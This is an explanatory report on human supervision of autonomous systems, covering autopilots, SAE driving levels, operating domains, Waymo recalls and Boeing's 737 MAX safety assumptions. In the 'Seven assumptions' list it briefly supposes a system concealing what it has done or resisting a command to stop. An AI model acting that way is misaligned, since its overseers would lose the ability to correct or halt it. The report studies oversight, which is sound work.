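# Human supervision of autonomous systems and what it assumes about their limits

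## What a human supervisor of an autonomous system does

An autonomous system is a machine that performs a task for long stretches without a person directing each step. Most still have a human supervisor, who watches the machine, judges what it does, and corrects or stops it when needed. Airline pilots supervise autopilots, and drivers supervise cars that steer and brake for themselves. Staff in distant control rooms answer queries from driverless taxis. More recently, programmers have begun to approve or reject the steps of AI software that writes code.

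In what engineers call supervisory control, a person sets goals, monitors and intervenes while a machine does the continuous work. *Research and Modeling of Supervisory Control Behavior* (Sheridan and Hennessy, 1984), the report of a workshop for the US National Research Council, traced the name to an analogy with managing staff. A manager gives general directions, and the staff turn them into detailed action and then summarise the results for the manager. In the strict sense, a computer takes the place of the staff and closes a control loop by measuring its surroundings through its own sensors, acting, and measuring again, with only a blanket authorisation from the supervisor. A looser sense also covers computers that turn an operator's command into detailed actions without feedback. The supervisor may not know which kind is in use, because in both cases they see and act through the computer.

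The simplest case in the workshop report is an elevator operator who sees a passenger coming and presses "door open" to override the automatic closing. In a power station or an airliner, by contrast, Sheridan and Hennessy observed that no supervisor can be aware of everything going on at once, and might not be able to take it all in even if the information were available. What the supervisor can judge depends heavily on what the machine displays.

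### How an autopilot works

To turn due west on autopilot, a pilot uses a knob to select a heading of 270 degrees. *Automated Flight Control*, a chapter in a US Federal Aviation Administration handbook for pilots, describes what happens next. The autopilot's computer reads the present heading and bank angle from the aircraft's sensors, calculates which way to turn and how far, and sets a bank angle, usually of 30 degrees or less. Electromechanical devices called servos then move the control surfaces on the wings and tail. As the aircraft turns, the computer uses new sensor readings to make further corrections. This cycle of measuring, comparing with a target and correcting is called the control loop.

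An automated system's mode is the setting that determines what the loop is currently controlling and to what target. In heading mode an autopilot holds a compass direction, and in altitude mode it holds a barometric pressure. In navigation mode it follows a route from the flight management system, the computer into which the crew enter the flight plan. On airliners the autopilot's modes also pair with those of an autothrottle, which sets engine thrust. The Flight Safety Foundation's *FSF ALAR Briefing Note 1.2* (2000) explains that when the throttles hold a fixed thrust, the autopilot holds airspeed by pitching the nose up or down, and when the throttles hold airspeed, the autopilot uses pitch to hold an altitude or a rate of climb. The same movement of the nose can therefore serve to control airspeed in one mode and altitude or rate of climb in another, so a pilot who has misread the mode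 will misinterpret what the aircraft is doing.

A pilot supervising an autopilot has to judge whether its target still makes sense, because the autopilot only follows that target, even when it is working properly. In heading mode, it does not follow the programmed route and will hold the selected heading until the fuel runs out. The FAA warns that if a pilot commands a climb steeper than the engines can sustain, the aircraft will fly itself into a stall.

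The pilot can disconnect the autopilot with a switch. The autopilot may also disconnect by itself after a malfunction, in an unusual attitude or when someone pushes too hard on the controls, according to CFI Notebook's *Flight Management & Autopilot Systems*, a page for student pilots. The FAA tells pilots either to leave an engaged autopilot alone or to switch it off, because pilots who tried to "help" it have sometimes caused it to sense false conditions and trim the aircraft to the limit. In "more than a few events" this led to a total loss of control and a crash.

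### Six functions and one flight

In *Automation*, Thomas Sheridan, the MIT engineer who chaired the 1983 workshop, divides the supervisor's work into six functions: planning, programming, monitoring, diagnosing, intervening and learning. The workshop report lists only five and does not treat diagnosis as a separate function. An airliner in cruise shows why diagnosis should be listed separately.

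The crew do most of their planning before departure, when they settle the route, altitude and fuel. They then program the route into the flight management system and set nearer targets, such as the next altitude, on a control panel. Mistakes at this point are easy to miss. The Flight Safety Foundation lists a wrong waypoint, a wrong altitude and a mode armed by accident among the errors that can put an aircraft on a bad path if nobody catches them.

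Pilots monitor an aircraft's automation by comparing the display of active modes with the flight instruments. According to the Flight Safety Foundation, they should always know what they instructed the aircraft to do, whether it is doing that, and what they have planned for it to do next. Crews have often failed to do this. A Foundation task force studied 76 approach-and-landing accidents and serious incidents from 1984 through 1997 and found that poor interaction with automatic flight systems was one of several causal factors in 20 percent. The crews involved were unaware of the active modes or unfamiliar with the systems.

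FAA memorandum ANM-99-01 recounts a case that the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) began investigating in 1991. An airliner was cruising at about 31,000 feet when the crew noticed that the "FAIL" lights of the inertial navigation system had come on. They cross-checked the instrument panel and found that the aircraft was banked steeply to the right. It lost nearly 10,000 feet of altitude.

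The crew's first clue was a set of lights about navigation equipment, but the danger was the aircraft's bank. Diagnosis means working out what the machine is doing from conflicting or incomplete signs, and a crew can watch carefully and still get it wrong. Intervening means taking the task away from the automation, in this case by flying the aircraft by hand. In principle, diagnosis comes first, but when the flight path is in doubt, the Flight Safety Foundation advises crews to restore the path and airspeed before trying to analyse or reprogram the system.

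Learning is the last function in the cycle. A crew learns from its own flights, but in this case the FAA also drew a lesson, citing incidents of this kind as grounds for re-examining how it certifies autopilots. The functions also run at different speeds. In Sheridan and Hennessy's scheme, a supervisor monitors and makes small adjustments in very short cycles, and moves between intervening and giving new instructions in intermediate ones. What the supervisor learns feeds back into planning only after a long delay.

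### Driver assistance and driverless cars

In cars, the same work is divided differently. *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), from the engineering standards body SAE International, provides the usual vocabulary and sorts driving automation into six levels. At Levels 1 and 2, a driver-assistance system performs part of the driving, and a human driver performs the rest and supervises the system. At Levels 3 to 5, an automated driving system performs all of the driving while engaged. Driverless operation is a narrower category in which nobody in the vehicle is driving or standing by to drive.

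| Level | What the system does while engaged | Who must act when something goes wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (no automation) | At most, warns or intervenes for a moment | The driver |
| 1 (driver assistance) | Steers or controls speed, not both | The driver, immediately |
| 2 (partial) | Steers and controls speed while the driver watches the road | The driver, immediately |
| 3 (conditional) | All the driving, under stated conditions | A person on standby, after an alert or an obvious failure |
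| 4 (high) | All the driving, under stated conditions | The system, which must bring the vehicle to a safe stop unaided |
| 5 (full) | All the driving, wherever a human driver could manage | The system, as at Level 4 |

The "stated conditions" are the operational design domain, the kinds of road, weather, speed and so on for which the makers designed the system.

At Level 2, the person in the driver's seat is still driving, "even if your feet are off the pedals", according to the plain-language chart in SAE Update's *SAE J3016 Levels of Driving Automation* (2022). A Level 2 car can look the same from outside as a Level 4 car, since both steer, accelerate and brake. Some Level 3 cars can pull over by themselves when there is a clear shoulder, but they are not Level 4 unless they can stop safely whenever necessary, so a person must still stand by.

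The manufacturer assigns the level, and SAE International notes that nobody can derive it by observation. The level describes the role the design gives each party, whatever the person actually does. A driver who stops watching the road while using adaptive cruise control, which keeps the distance to the car ahead, keeps the role of driver "even while s/he is neglecting it". Anyone judging a real arrangement can use the table to see who should act, but not to predict whether that person will.

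### Five supervisory roles

Across aircraft, cars and software, supervisors fill five distinct roles, which make different demands on them.

A continuous monitor watches the system the whole time and steps in without waiting for an alarm. This is the job of the driver at Levels 1 and 2 and of the airline pilot who is not handling the controls. The FAA says it began to favour the title "pilot monitoring" over "pilot not flying" in 2003 because a title should describe what someone does. In the same document, it cites the later crashes of Air France flight 447 and Asiana flight 214 as leading examples of inadequate monitoring. *The Rise of the AI Co-Pilot* cites Lisanne Bainbridge's 1983 argument that automation itself erodes the skills and awareness a person needs for this work.

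A standby driver or pilot may attend to other things but must be ready to take over. At Level 3, SAE International calls this person a fallback-ready user, where the fallback is whoever or whatever must act when the system fails or reaches its limits. The standard requires such a user to be receptive, which is less demanding than monitoring, since people can notice a fire alarm or a ringing telephone without watching for it. The standby driver should feel and respond to a burst tyre that pulls the car hard to the left, but is not expected to notice if the glass drops out of a side mirror.

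A remote assistant gives a driverless vehicle information or advice from a distance but does not steer or brake it. In one of the standard's examples, a vehicle stops before an object in its lane that seems too large to drive over. The assistant looks through the vehicle's cameras, sees that the object is an empty bag and instructs the vehicle to proceed. A person who steers or brakes from a distance is a remote driver and needs a far better connection.

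An approver accepts or rejects individual actions before the system carries them out. Some AI software gives the user this role through approval prompts, which request permission for the next step. The role can easily become a formality. Manheim and Homewood (2025), in *Limits of Safe AI Deployment*, warn that a person who merely approves a decision the computer has already made lends "a veneer of human oversight" to an automated process.

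A reviewer examines what the system has already done by reading logs, hearing appeals or investigating accidents. Banks rely partly on review to find and reverse fraudulent payments. Review works only where the reviewer can detect the error and someone can still undo or repair the damage at an acceptable cost.

One person can pass through several of these roles in an hour. The driver of a Level 3 car drives to the motorway, becomes the standby after engaging the system, and is the driver again at the exit.

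### Control and oversight

Manheim and Homewood use "supervision" to cover two activities that laws and standards often conflate. Control takes place before or during operation and aims to prevent failures. Oversight takes place at the level of management or policy, or after the fact, and works by detecting failures, correcting them and giving people incentives to avoid future ones. Control does not always require a person's involvement at the time. For example, fuel injection in a car engine runs too fast for anyone to supervise, so engineers set its limits in advance.

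The 1991 case involved both control and oversight. The crew exercised control when they took charge of the banking aircraft. The investigation and the review of certification policy were oversight, and came too late to help anyone on that flight. They could protect later passengers only if someone used the findings to change a design, rule or procedure. Manheim and Homewood argue more generally that oversight meant to prevent harm must work through some form of control.

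Oversight and control are hard to distinguish when a person watches in real time. An inspector who rejects faulty goods at the end of a production line exercises oversight if the line and the inspection are treated as two systems, and control if they are treated as one. Manheim and Homewood let management choose, provided it documents the choice. For a designer, it is more useful to ask whether the person can still change the outcome, because a monitor who sees a fault but has no time or means to stop it is in effect a reviewer.

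### Seven assumptions

An AI agent is an AI model that pursues a goal over many steps by using software tools, with limited human input. A coding agent, for instance, may read a company's files, change them, run tests and revise its work many times between human instructions.

Every arrangement described so far, whether the machine is an autopilot or an agent, works only under certain conditions, and these can lapse without any change to the machine. Manheim and Homewood give the example of a self-driving car that responds to trouble by pulling over and awaiting instructions. The design presumes that somebody is there to notice. If the operator starts using the car for deliveries with nobody inside, that may no longer be true. They therefore want anyone who documents a method of supervision to record the assumptions that make it viable. Seven recur across aircraft, cars and agents:

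1. The makers can state in advance the limits within which the system works.
2. When the system fails, it gives some sign that the supervisor can detect.
3. The time between that sign and the harm is long enough for the supervisor to understand and act.
4. The supervisor has the skill, the information and the attention to judge correctly and intervene.
5. There is a safe state, such as a car parked off the road, that the system or the supervisor can reach when the task cannot continue.
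6. Failures do not come all at once, whether in many machines together or in a machine and its supervisor.
7. The system does not work against its supervisor, for example by concealing what it has done or resisting a command to stop.

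## Stating what the system can do and where it must stop

Supervision starts with a written statement of the conditions in which the machine may run. For a driving system, this is called the operational design domain. Engineers test the vehicle within this domain, regulators approve it for use there, and the supervisor uses the domain's limits to learn when to expect trouble. This assumes that the makers know which conditions matter and can state the limits in advance, and that a person or system on the road can tell whether those conditions still hold.

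### A motorway system on paper

The UN rules on automated driving adopted in June 2026 require manufacturers to describe the domain in which a system is designed to operate. According to *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), by the law firm Sidley, the description must cover geographic limits, road type and condition, speed limits, weather, lighting, and the other road users and traffic the vehicle will meet. An older UN rule, Regulation 157, already sets some of these limits for automated lane-keeping systems. It allows them only on roads that bar pedestrians and cyclists and have a physical barrier between opposing lanes, and only at speeds up to 130 km/h.

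Suppose a maker wants to sell a Level 3 system for motorways, one that does all the driving while a person stands by. Its domain might look like this (the figures are invented):

| Condition | Written limit | What ends it | How the car could tell |
|---|---|---|---|
| Road | Mapped motorways with a central barrier | The exit ramp, or the end of the mapped stretch | Its position on the map, well ahead |
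| Speed | 0 to 110 km/h | The driver accelerates past 110 | Wheel sensors |
| Weather | Dry or light rain, road above 3 °C, visibility over 200 metres | Heavy rain, fog, ice | Rain sensor, thermometer, the range at which cameras still pick out lane markings |
| Lighting | Day or night, without dazzling sun | Glare at sunrise or sunset | Loss of contrast in the camera image |
| Traffic | No roadworks, no police directing vehicles | Cones, a closed lane, an officer's signal | Live map data if current, otherwise only on sight |
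| Car and driver | All sensors working, driver belted and awake | A fault, or a driver who falls asleep | Self-tests and a cabin camera |

A limit based on the type of road is easy to apply, because the car can predict the end of the motorway kilometres ahead. Weather limits are harder, since "heavy rain" becomes usable only when someone defines it with a number and fits a sensor that can measure it. Low sun and a wet road may also each be acceptable alone but blind a camera together, and no maker can list or test every such pairing.

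Roadworks are harder still, since workers may put out the cones before anyone updates the map. Waymo, Alphabet's driverless-taxi company, had this problem in the autumn of 2026. According to *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026), its recall documents list eight incidents involving closed freeway lanes between 1 October and 6 November and three more on 9 November. Nobody was hurt. California barred the cars from its freeways, and Waymo then withdrew freeway trips across the country. In effect, the company narrowed the domain to exclude freeways, where it could not yet rely on the cars to recognise closed lanes and keep out of them.

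### Autopilots and automatic landing

In aviation, the equivalent text is the aircraft flight manual, which the authority approves together with the aircraft. For an ordinary autopilot, the manual gives limits such as the lowest height at which the crew may engage the autopilot after take-off and the height by which they must disconnect it on an approach they will finish by hand.

Automatic landing has a longer list of conditions. The aircraft typically needs two working autopilots, radio altimeters that measure height above the ground, and receivers for the instrument landing system. This system uses a pair of radio beams to mark the runway's centreline and the path down to it, and the runway's beams must be of the right quality. The wind must also be within limits, which on the Airbus A320 are usually 30 knots from ahead, 20 from the side and 10 from behind. The crew must have the training,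 and the airline must hold an approval for landings in low visibility. If any condition isn't met, the crew have to land by hand, wait or go elsewhere.

An automatic landing can be ended by anything that disconnects an ordinary autopilot, or by the loss of a radio beam or a required altimeter. Above a set height, called the alert height, the normal response to such a failure is to abandon the landing and climb away. Below it, a "fail-operational" system has enough duplicate equipment to complete the landing after a single failure. A "fail-passive" system disconnects without disturbing the flight path much, and the pilot must take over at once. The written limits therefore depend partly on what the system can do without help after a failure.

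These limits are unusually dependable, largely because people keep the aircraft's surroundings within the specification. Engineers survey the runway and calibrate the beams, and in fog, controllers keep vehicles and other aircraft out of the areas where they would distort the signal. Nobody can control a city street in this way. Even so, the autopilot does not normally check every limit. For example, it usually does not break off a landing because the wind is too strong, so the crew have to compare the tower's wind report with the manual.

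### Who notices the boundary

A written limit protects people only if something happens when the machine reaches it. In the safest arrangement, the system detects that it is about to leave its domain, then hands control to a person or stops. A car that drives itself on the motorway works this way when it detects that its exit is approaching. The supervisor only has to respond to a request.

Detection has to lead to the right response, though. On 20 April 2026, an empty Waymo car came to a flooded stretch of road with a 40 mph limit. According to *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), which Waymo filed with the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, the car detected water that it might be unable to cross and drove on at reduced speed. As an interim remedy, Waymo narrowed the approved scope of operation the same day, using weather controls and map changes to keep cars away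 from faster roads when and where flooding was more likely. This moved the decision from the car that had reached the water to people and software that could act beforehand.

With Level 2 driver assistance, the driver often has to notice when the car has left the conditions the system was designed for. The manual may reserve the system for motorways, but unless the maker has built in a block, it will also engage on a road with crossings and steer just as smoothly there. This is dangerous because the driver gets no cue that anything has changed and has to remember the rule while everything seems fine. In 2016, a Tesla using Autopilot, the company's driver-assistance system, hit a lorry crossing a highway at Williston, Florida, and the Tesla's driver died. The NTSB investigated and found that drivers could use Autopilot on roads for which Tesla had not designed it. It recommended that makers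 restrict such systems to the conditions they were built for.

Drivers may also not know which kind of system they have. The FIA, the international federation of motoring clubs, warned in *First UN Global Regulations on Automated Driving Systems Adopted* (2026) that people can mistake hands-free assistance for self-driving. Some then trust it too much and pay less attention to the road. The FIA also said regulators should not underestimate the demands on users who must supervise.

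The worst case is when nobody notices that the system has met a condition it can't handle. The system carries on without asking a person to take over, sounding an alarm or trying to stop, and anyone on board may be reading with the maker's permission. The first sign of the problem may then be the harm itself. A written domain doesn't help if it omits the condition, or if it includes the condition but no sensor can recognise it. Because every car in a fleet runs the same software, they all have the same blind spot.

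### What the law asks of people at the limit

On 24 June 2026 the UN's forum for vehicle rules adopted its first worldwide framework for systems that do all the driving. In *UN automated driving regulation*, Gardner (2026) describes the framework's central standard as the safety of a competent and careful human driver. The framework has two largely parallel texts. UN Regulation 185 is for countries that approve vehicles before sale and recognise one another's approvals. Global Technical Regulation 26 belongs to a separate agreement whose members include the United States, where manufacturers certify their own vehicles.

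Both texts require the manufacturer to present a safety case, a structured set of claims, arguments and evidence that the vehicle poses no unreasonable risk. Neither relies mainly on pass marks. For the motorway car, one claim might be that it always asks the driver to take over before the mapped road ends. The argument would explain how the map and positioning system ensure this, and the evidence would come from simulation, test tracks and public roads. The authority can audit the reasoning and ask for demonstrations. Sidley points out that the global regulation sets no quantitative performance requirements. Much therefore depends on whether the manufacturer has described the domain and its hazards completely, because a safety case can be sound throughout and still omit a situation that its writers did not think of.

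The UN rules divide automated driving systems by whether they need a person. *The UN GTR for ADS*, by the vehicle-security company AUTOCRYPT, explains that one class relies on a fallback user, who resumes control on request. The system must verify that this person is ready before handing over. If the person does not respond, the vehicle must bring itself to a "mitigated risk condition", the UN's name for what this report calls a minimal risk condition. The other class has no fallback user, so the system must respond to reaching its limits by itself. Systems in both classes must recognise those limits. The fallback user's duty begins with the request, and under the older Regulation 157 a driver has ten seconds to respond before the car starts to stop itself.

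Much of the detail is still unsettled. GlobalAutoRegs, a website that indexes the UN working papers, summarizes those from the drafting group's October 2026 meeting in Sydney. Canada, Finland, the Netherlands, Norway and a European road-safety body wanted a stricter test of when a user is "suitably engaged", requiring the person to be physically able to reach the controls and to have already responded properly to the handover. A British paper listed open questions about what should happen after a vehicle leaves its domain, including what a vehicle with no fallback user must record. Another British paper identified requirements in Regulation 185 that have no matching assessment provision, so an assessor would have to decide how to check them.

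The two classes of vehicle differ in how they can respond to police officers. When an officer waves down a car with a fallback user, the car can leave the response to that user. For other vehicles, draft guidance summarised by GlobalAutoRegs lets manufacturers use remote intervention or allow the officer to drive. Rivers reported that the second of Waymo's two recalls in November 2026 concerned cars that did not stay stopped for police hand signals.

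As of early December 2026, Regulation 185 is not in force. The formal notice from the United Nations (2026), dated 30 July, opened a six-month period for objections, and the regulation will take effect at the end of January 2027 unless more than a fifth of the member countries object. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* had expected the framework to take effect about a month after adoption. The global text binds nobody directly, because each country must decide whether and how to write it into its own law. Sidley thinks the United States almost certainly will not adopt it, though American regulators and manufacturers may still use it as a benchmark.

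Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 defines a "user-in-charge" as someone who sits where they could control the vehicle while an authorised feature drives it. They are not responsible for how the car drives during that time and are immune from most offences that arise from it, but they keep other duties, such as having insurance. They become answerable as a driver again once the car has issued a demand to take over and the allotted time has run out. Because their duty depends on this demand, the law does not require them to work out unaided that the car has left its domain.

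For journeys with no user-in-charge, the Act requires a licensed operator, a company that must oversee the vehicle and deal with any problems during the journey. The operator must therefore handle a breakdown on a fast road, and the passengers have no driving duties. In July 2026 Gardner wrote that the secondary legislation on authorisation, operator licensing and in-use monitoring had yet to be developed. Until those rules exist, the Act makes the operator responsible but does not specify what a competent operator must have in place.

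Since 2021, Germany's Road Traffic Act has required every driverless vehicle to have a "technical supervisor", a natural person who can switch off the driving system from outside and approve a manoeuvre that the vehicle proposes when it cannot continue within the rules. If a lorry blocks the lane and the only way past is over a solid line, the vehicle stops, proposes crossing the line and waits for approval. The supervisor does not have to watch the vehicle continuously, but must act on its reports about its condition and contact the passengers if it has come to a safe stop. Vehicles may run without a driver only in operating areas that the competent state authority has approved.

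So the British user-in-charge, the German technical supervisor and the UN's fallback user all depend on the vehicle to detect when it needs human help and request it. This division of labour is sensible, because people are poor at spotting a system's limits when nothing on the road marks them. Failures that trigger no request must be found afterwards. The UN framework provides for this by requiring manufacturers to monitor their vehicles in service and report safety-relevant events, which is the work of a reviewer, as defined earlier.

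### School buses: a limit found in use

American drivers must stop for a school bus that is flashing its red lights or has extended the stop sign on its side. In autumn 2025, some Waymo cars stopped or slowed for such buses and then drove on. In Atlanta, a car with no safety driver on board went around the front of a bus, close to children getting off, and then down the bus's entire left side, according to NHTSA's *Investigation PE25013*. In one of the Austin incidents, a car paused and then set off while a student was crossing the street, according to a Reuters report reprinted in Claims Journal as *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026).

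An ordinary list of roads, speeds and weather would not have excluded these places, which were city streets of the kind the cars served every day. Waymo explained in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) that the fault lay in how two pieces of software worked together. Waymo had designed the cars to avoid holding up priority vehicles, including public buses and school buses. A software release dated 20 August 2025 changed how the cars predicted what other road users intended to do. After that change, a car waiting at a school bus could calculate that it was in the bus's way, and it would then move off to stop blocking it. This would not have triggered a call for help, because the software treated moving off as correct behaviour.

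The older feature had not caused this problem before the release. A statement of limits that was accurate in July could therefore be wrong in September, even though the roads and the written operating domain had not changed. Waymo's system had driven more than 100 million miles by July 2025, but those miles were evidence about earlier versions of the software.

The fault was also rare enough for testing to miss. Waymo knew of 12 related citations between 25 September and 14 November. According to NHTSA, the fleet drove about two million miles a week, so it would have driven about 14 million miles in those seven weeks, or roughly 1.2 million per citation. Citations surely undercount the events, but a test programme of a few hundred thousand miles could still easily have encountered none.

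Waymo found the cause in October, while analysing a rise in the number of cars passing extended stop arms. It installed a fix across the fleet between 5 and 17 November and filed a recall covering 3,067 vehicles on 10 December. No collisions had occurred. Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025) reports that the company believed the update made its cars better than human drivers in these situations. However, the Austin school district told NHTSA of five more incidents in November, after the update. School Transportation News' *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses* reported that the district's count had reached 24 by mid-January. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) describes a January incident on a clear, dry morning, in which a remote assistant wrongly told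 the car that the bus's signals were not active.

On 6 November 2026 NHTSA opened a recall query into 2,895 Waymo vehicles to formally review whether a software fix had worked. The agency said most of the school bus incidents it had identified came after 17 November 2025, when Waymo finished installing the fix. Waymo replied that it had made "significant improvements to vehicle behavior around school buses" and had received no citations since March. Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026) quotes Waymo's statement from Reuters and TechCrunch.

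Both statements may be true. The update did not end the problem, but the fact that most incidents came after it does not prove that it achieved nothing, because the period before it lasted only about two months and the period after it was much longer. The later incidents may also have other causes, as the remote assistant's mistake suggests, and NHTSA is looking into that. Eight months without a citation is encouraging, but those months include the summer holidays, when few school buses run, and a citation requires somebody to record the car and follow up. NHTSA has kept the total number of incidents confidential, so outsiders cannot calculate a rate.

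The Austin district had asked for a simpler measure, which was for Waymo to stay off the roads on school mornings and afternoons, when the buses were running. This would have changed the operational design domain, as Waymo later did for floods and freeways. The company would have lost some of its busiest hours. But because the limit depended only on the time, it would not have relied on cars to recognise stop arms or on remote assistants to judge them correctly.

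## Checking what the safety assessment expects of the human

A machine's parts can fail even when it operates within its written limits. Before an airliner can carry passengers, its manufacturer has to predict what each failure would do and show that the dangerous ones are rare enough. If the manufacturer expects the pilots to notice a fault and deal with it, it can rate the fault as less severe and build the equipment to a less demanding standard. The lower rating depends on the failure being clear enough for the crew to recognise. Boeing assumed this when it assessed the 737 MAX, and 346 people died in two crashes.

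### How certification counts on the crew

The FAA's *System Design and Analysis* (2024) describes the usual method for large aircraft. In a functional hazard assessment, the manufacturer considers what would happen if each of the aircraft's functions stopped or worked wrongly. It then gives each failure a hazard class based on the severity of its effects, and the class determines how often the failure is allowed to occur.

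| Hazard class | Effect on the aircraft and the people aboard | Effect on the crew | Highest permitted rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minor | Slightly smaller safety margins, some discomfort | Slightly more work | About 1 in 1,000 flight hours |
| Major | Significantly smaller margins, possibly injuries | Significantly more work | About 1 in 100,000 |
| Hazardous | Much smaller margins, a few serious or fatal injuries | So much work that nobody can rely on them to do it accurately or completely | About 1 in 10 million |
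| Catastrophic | Multiple deaths, usually with loss of the aircraft | Death or incapacity | About 1 in a billion |

The rates are order-of-magnitude figures that the FAA uses to supplement engineering judgement. Under a separate rule, with narrow exceptions, no single fault may cause a catastrophic failure, however unlikely that fault is. The class also affects how much checking is needed. A hazardous or catastrophic failure normally requires a detailed safety analysis, whereas for a major one the manufacturer can often rely on the good record of similar equipment.

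The crew's ability to recognise a failure and act on it can help lower the failure's class, although the FAA warns manufacturers not to use it in place of sound design. A manufacturer that relies on the crew should verify that the aircraft gives the expected sign, that pilots will recognise it, and that they can reasonably be expected to respond correctly and in time. Engineers, pilots and human factors specialists, who study how people work with machines, make these judgements. In complex cases, they may need to confirm their judgements in a simulator or in flight.

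The FAA does not require anyone to estimate how often the crew will respond incorrectly, because it does not consider such estimates feasible at present. If the specialists judge that the signs are recognisable and the workload is not excessive, the manufacturer may assume that the crew will respond successfully, so the analysis in effect includes a failure rate for the equipment but not for the crew.

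A made-up example shows how much can depend on this. Suppose a fault occurs once in 100,000 flight hours, the limit for a major failure, and kills everyone on board unless the crew responds correctly. If *p* is the chance that a crew fails to do so, the rate of fatal accidents is:

10⁻⁵ × *p* per flight hour

To stay within the 10⁻⁹ limit for catastrophic failures, *p* can be at most 10⁻⁴, meaning crews can fail no more than once in 10,000 times. A fleet flying 10 million hours a year would meet the fault about 100 times a year. It would lose about one aircraft a century if crews failed at that rate, and about one a year if they failed once in 100 times, which would still be a good rate for people surprised by a rare emergency.

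Testing could hardly establish the stricter figure. Even if 30,000 unsuspecting crews handled the fault without error, the result would only just support a failure rate below 1 in 10,000 at the usual 95 percent confidence level. And if the fault lay in a single component, the design would break the rule on single faults regardless of the calculated probability.

### MCAS and Boeing's four assumptions

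The 737 MAX has larger engines than the model before it. Boeing found that the engines and their housings tended to push the nose up at a high angle of attack (the angle between the wing and the oncoming air). If that angle becomes too large, the wing stalls and loses lift. Boeing therefore added software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS). It worked only when the autopilot was off and the flaps, which extend from the wings for take-off and landing, were fully retracted. When the angle of attack passed a threshold, MCAS tilted the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail, to bring the nose down.

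Pilots also move the stabiliser themselves, using switches on the control wheel, so that the aircraft holds its attitude without constant pressure on the controls. This is called trimming. They could stop or reverse MCAS with the same switches, but if the measured angle was still high, MCAS would start again five seconds later.

The aircraft had two angle-of-attack sensors, but MCAS used only one at a time and alternated between them from flight to flight. This account comes from *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), which the Democratic staff of the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure wrote after an 18-month investigation. If the sensor in use gave a falsely high reading, MCAS would push the nose down on an aircraft that was flying normally.

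Boeing had considered unwanted MCAS operation and rated it "major" in normal flight, according to the NTSB's *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019). When Boeing revised MCAS in 2016 to act at lower speeds as well, its pilots tried the new version in a simulator and the rating stayed the same. The rating depended on assumptions about pilots that Boeing used for all its models. Four of them were:

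- Pilots would readily recognise the unwanted movement and could counter it by moving the controls in the normal way, without a special procedure.
- This would not take exceptional skill or strength.
- Pilots would immediately relieve the extra force on the controls, for example by re-trimming.
- Pilots would follow the emergency steps they had learned by heart.

Those steps were part of the procedure for a runaway stabiliser, a known fault in which the trim motor drives the stabiliser towards one end of its travel. The pilots hold the control column firmly, disengage the autopilot, set two cutout switches that disconnect the electric trim, and trim by hand. Boeing expected them to respond within four seconds. The four assumptions were consistent with the FAA rules and guidance of the time, so the weakness was not only Boeing's.

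To check its rating, Boeing moved the stabiliser in a simulator as MCAS would have. The pilots saw the trim wheel turning, felt the column become heavier and noticed the nose dropping. But Boeing did not simulate the faulty sensor that would cause this. On the real aircraft, the same false reading would also set off the stick shaker, which vibrates the control column to warn of a stall, and alerts that the two pilots' airspeed and altitude readings disagreed. The simulator pilots had only the stabiliser's movement to deal with, so the test could not show whether they would have recognised it among the other warnings.

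Some Boeing employees came close to finding the problem. The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure describes 2012 simulator trials in which one pilot, with help from a colleague, dealt with the runaway in about four seconds. Another took more than ten seconds and found the result "catastrophic". An engineer asked colleagues whether they should assume that some pilots would not recognise the fault quickly enough. Boeing repeated the ten-second finding in six internal documents between 2015 and 2018, but the committee found no sign that anyone had passed it to the FAA.

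In December 2015, another engineer asked whether a single sensor failure could make MCAS malfunction. Participants at a June 2016 meeting discussed false high readings and concluded that Boeing did not need to redesign the system. According to the minutes, one reason was that other systems, such as the stick shaker, would also react to the failure, and the effect of MCAS would be small in comparison. Several systems would indeed react, but this was a reason for concern, because pilots would have to identify the small, dangerous effect among more noticeable ones.

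### Three crews with the same fault

The first crew was flying a Lion Air 737 MAX whose left sensor read about 20 degrees higher than its right. According to the FAA (2020), a repairer had miscalibrated the sensor and nobody had noticed. The captain's stick shaker started at takeoff and continued for the whole flight, and the two pilots' instruments showed different speeds and altitudes. After the crew retracted the flaps, MCAS pushed the nose down for ten seconds. The crew trimmed it back up, and the cycle repeated several times before they realised that the aircraft was trimming itself. The captain set the switches to cutout, then returned them to normal, and the problem came back almost at once. The captain set them to cutout again, and the crew trimmed by hand for the rest of the flight. They worked through three checklists and landed safely.

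On 29 October 2018, a different crew flew the same aircraft out of Jakarta as Lion Air flight 610. The stick shaker and the conflicting readings returned, and the first officer asked air traffic control what altitude and speed the radar showed. The pilots countered the first nose-down movements with their trim switches. They then extended the flaps for almost two minutes, which kept MCAS inactive until they retracted them. Over the next six minutes, MCAS pushed the nose down more than 20 times. The crew trimmed against it each time but did not fully cancel the last few movements. The aircraft crashed into the Java Sea, killing all 189 people on board.

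Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 took off from Addis Ababa on 10 March 2019. Shortly after lift-off, the reading from its left angle-of-attack sensor jumped to 74.5 degrees, 59 degrees above the right one. The stick shaker and a general warning light came on. After the crew retracted the flaps, MCAS pushed the nose down for nine seconds, and the captain only partly countered it. He completely countered the second nose-down movement, but the aircraft was still out of trim. The crew discussed the cutout switches, then used them.

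Setting the trim switches to cutout stopped MCAS, but it also disconnected the electric trim, and the pilots had to keep pulling on the column to hold the aircraft level. About 32 seconds before impact, the flight recorder registered two short electric trim inputs, which suggests the switches were no longer in the cutout position. Five seconds later MCAS moved the stabiliser again and the aircraft began to dive. All 157 people on board died.

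### Many alarms and no diagnosis

The NTSB found that the pilots responded differently on each of the three flights, and never as Boeing had assumed. Neither accident crew began the runaway stabiliser procedure at the first nose-down movement. The NTSB concluded that Boeing had not adequately considered how multiple alerts could affect pilots' responses. Boeing's simulator test and written safety assessment had both left out the other effects of a faulty sensor.

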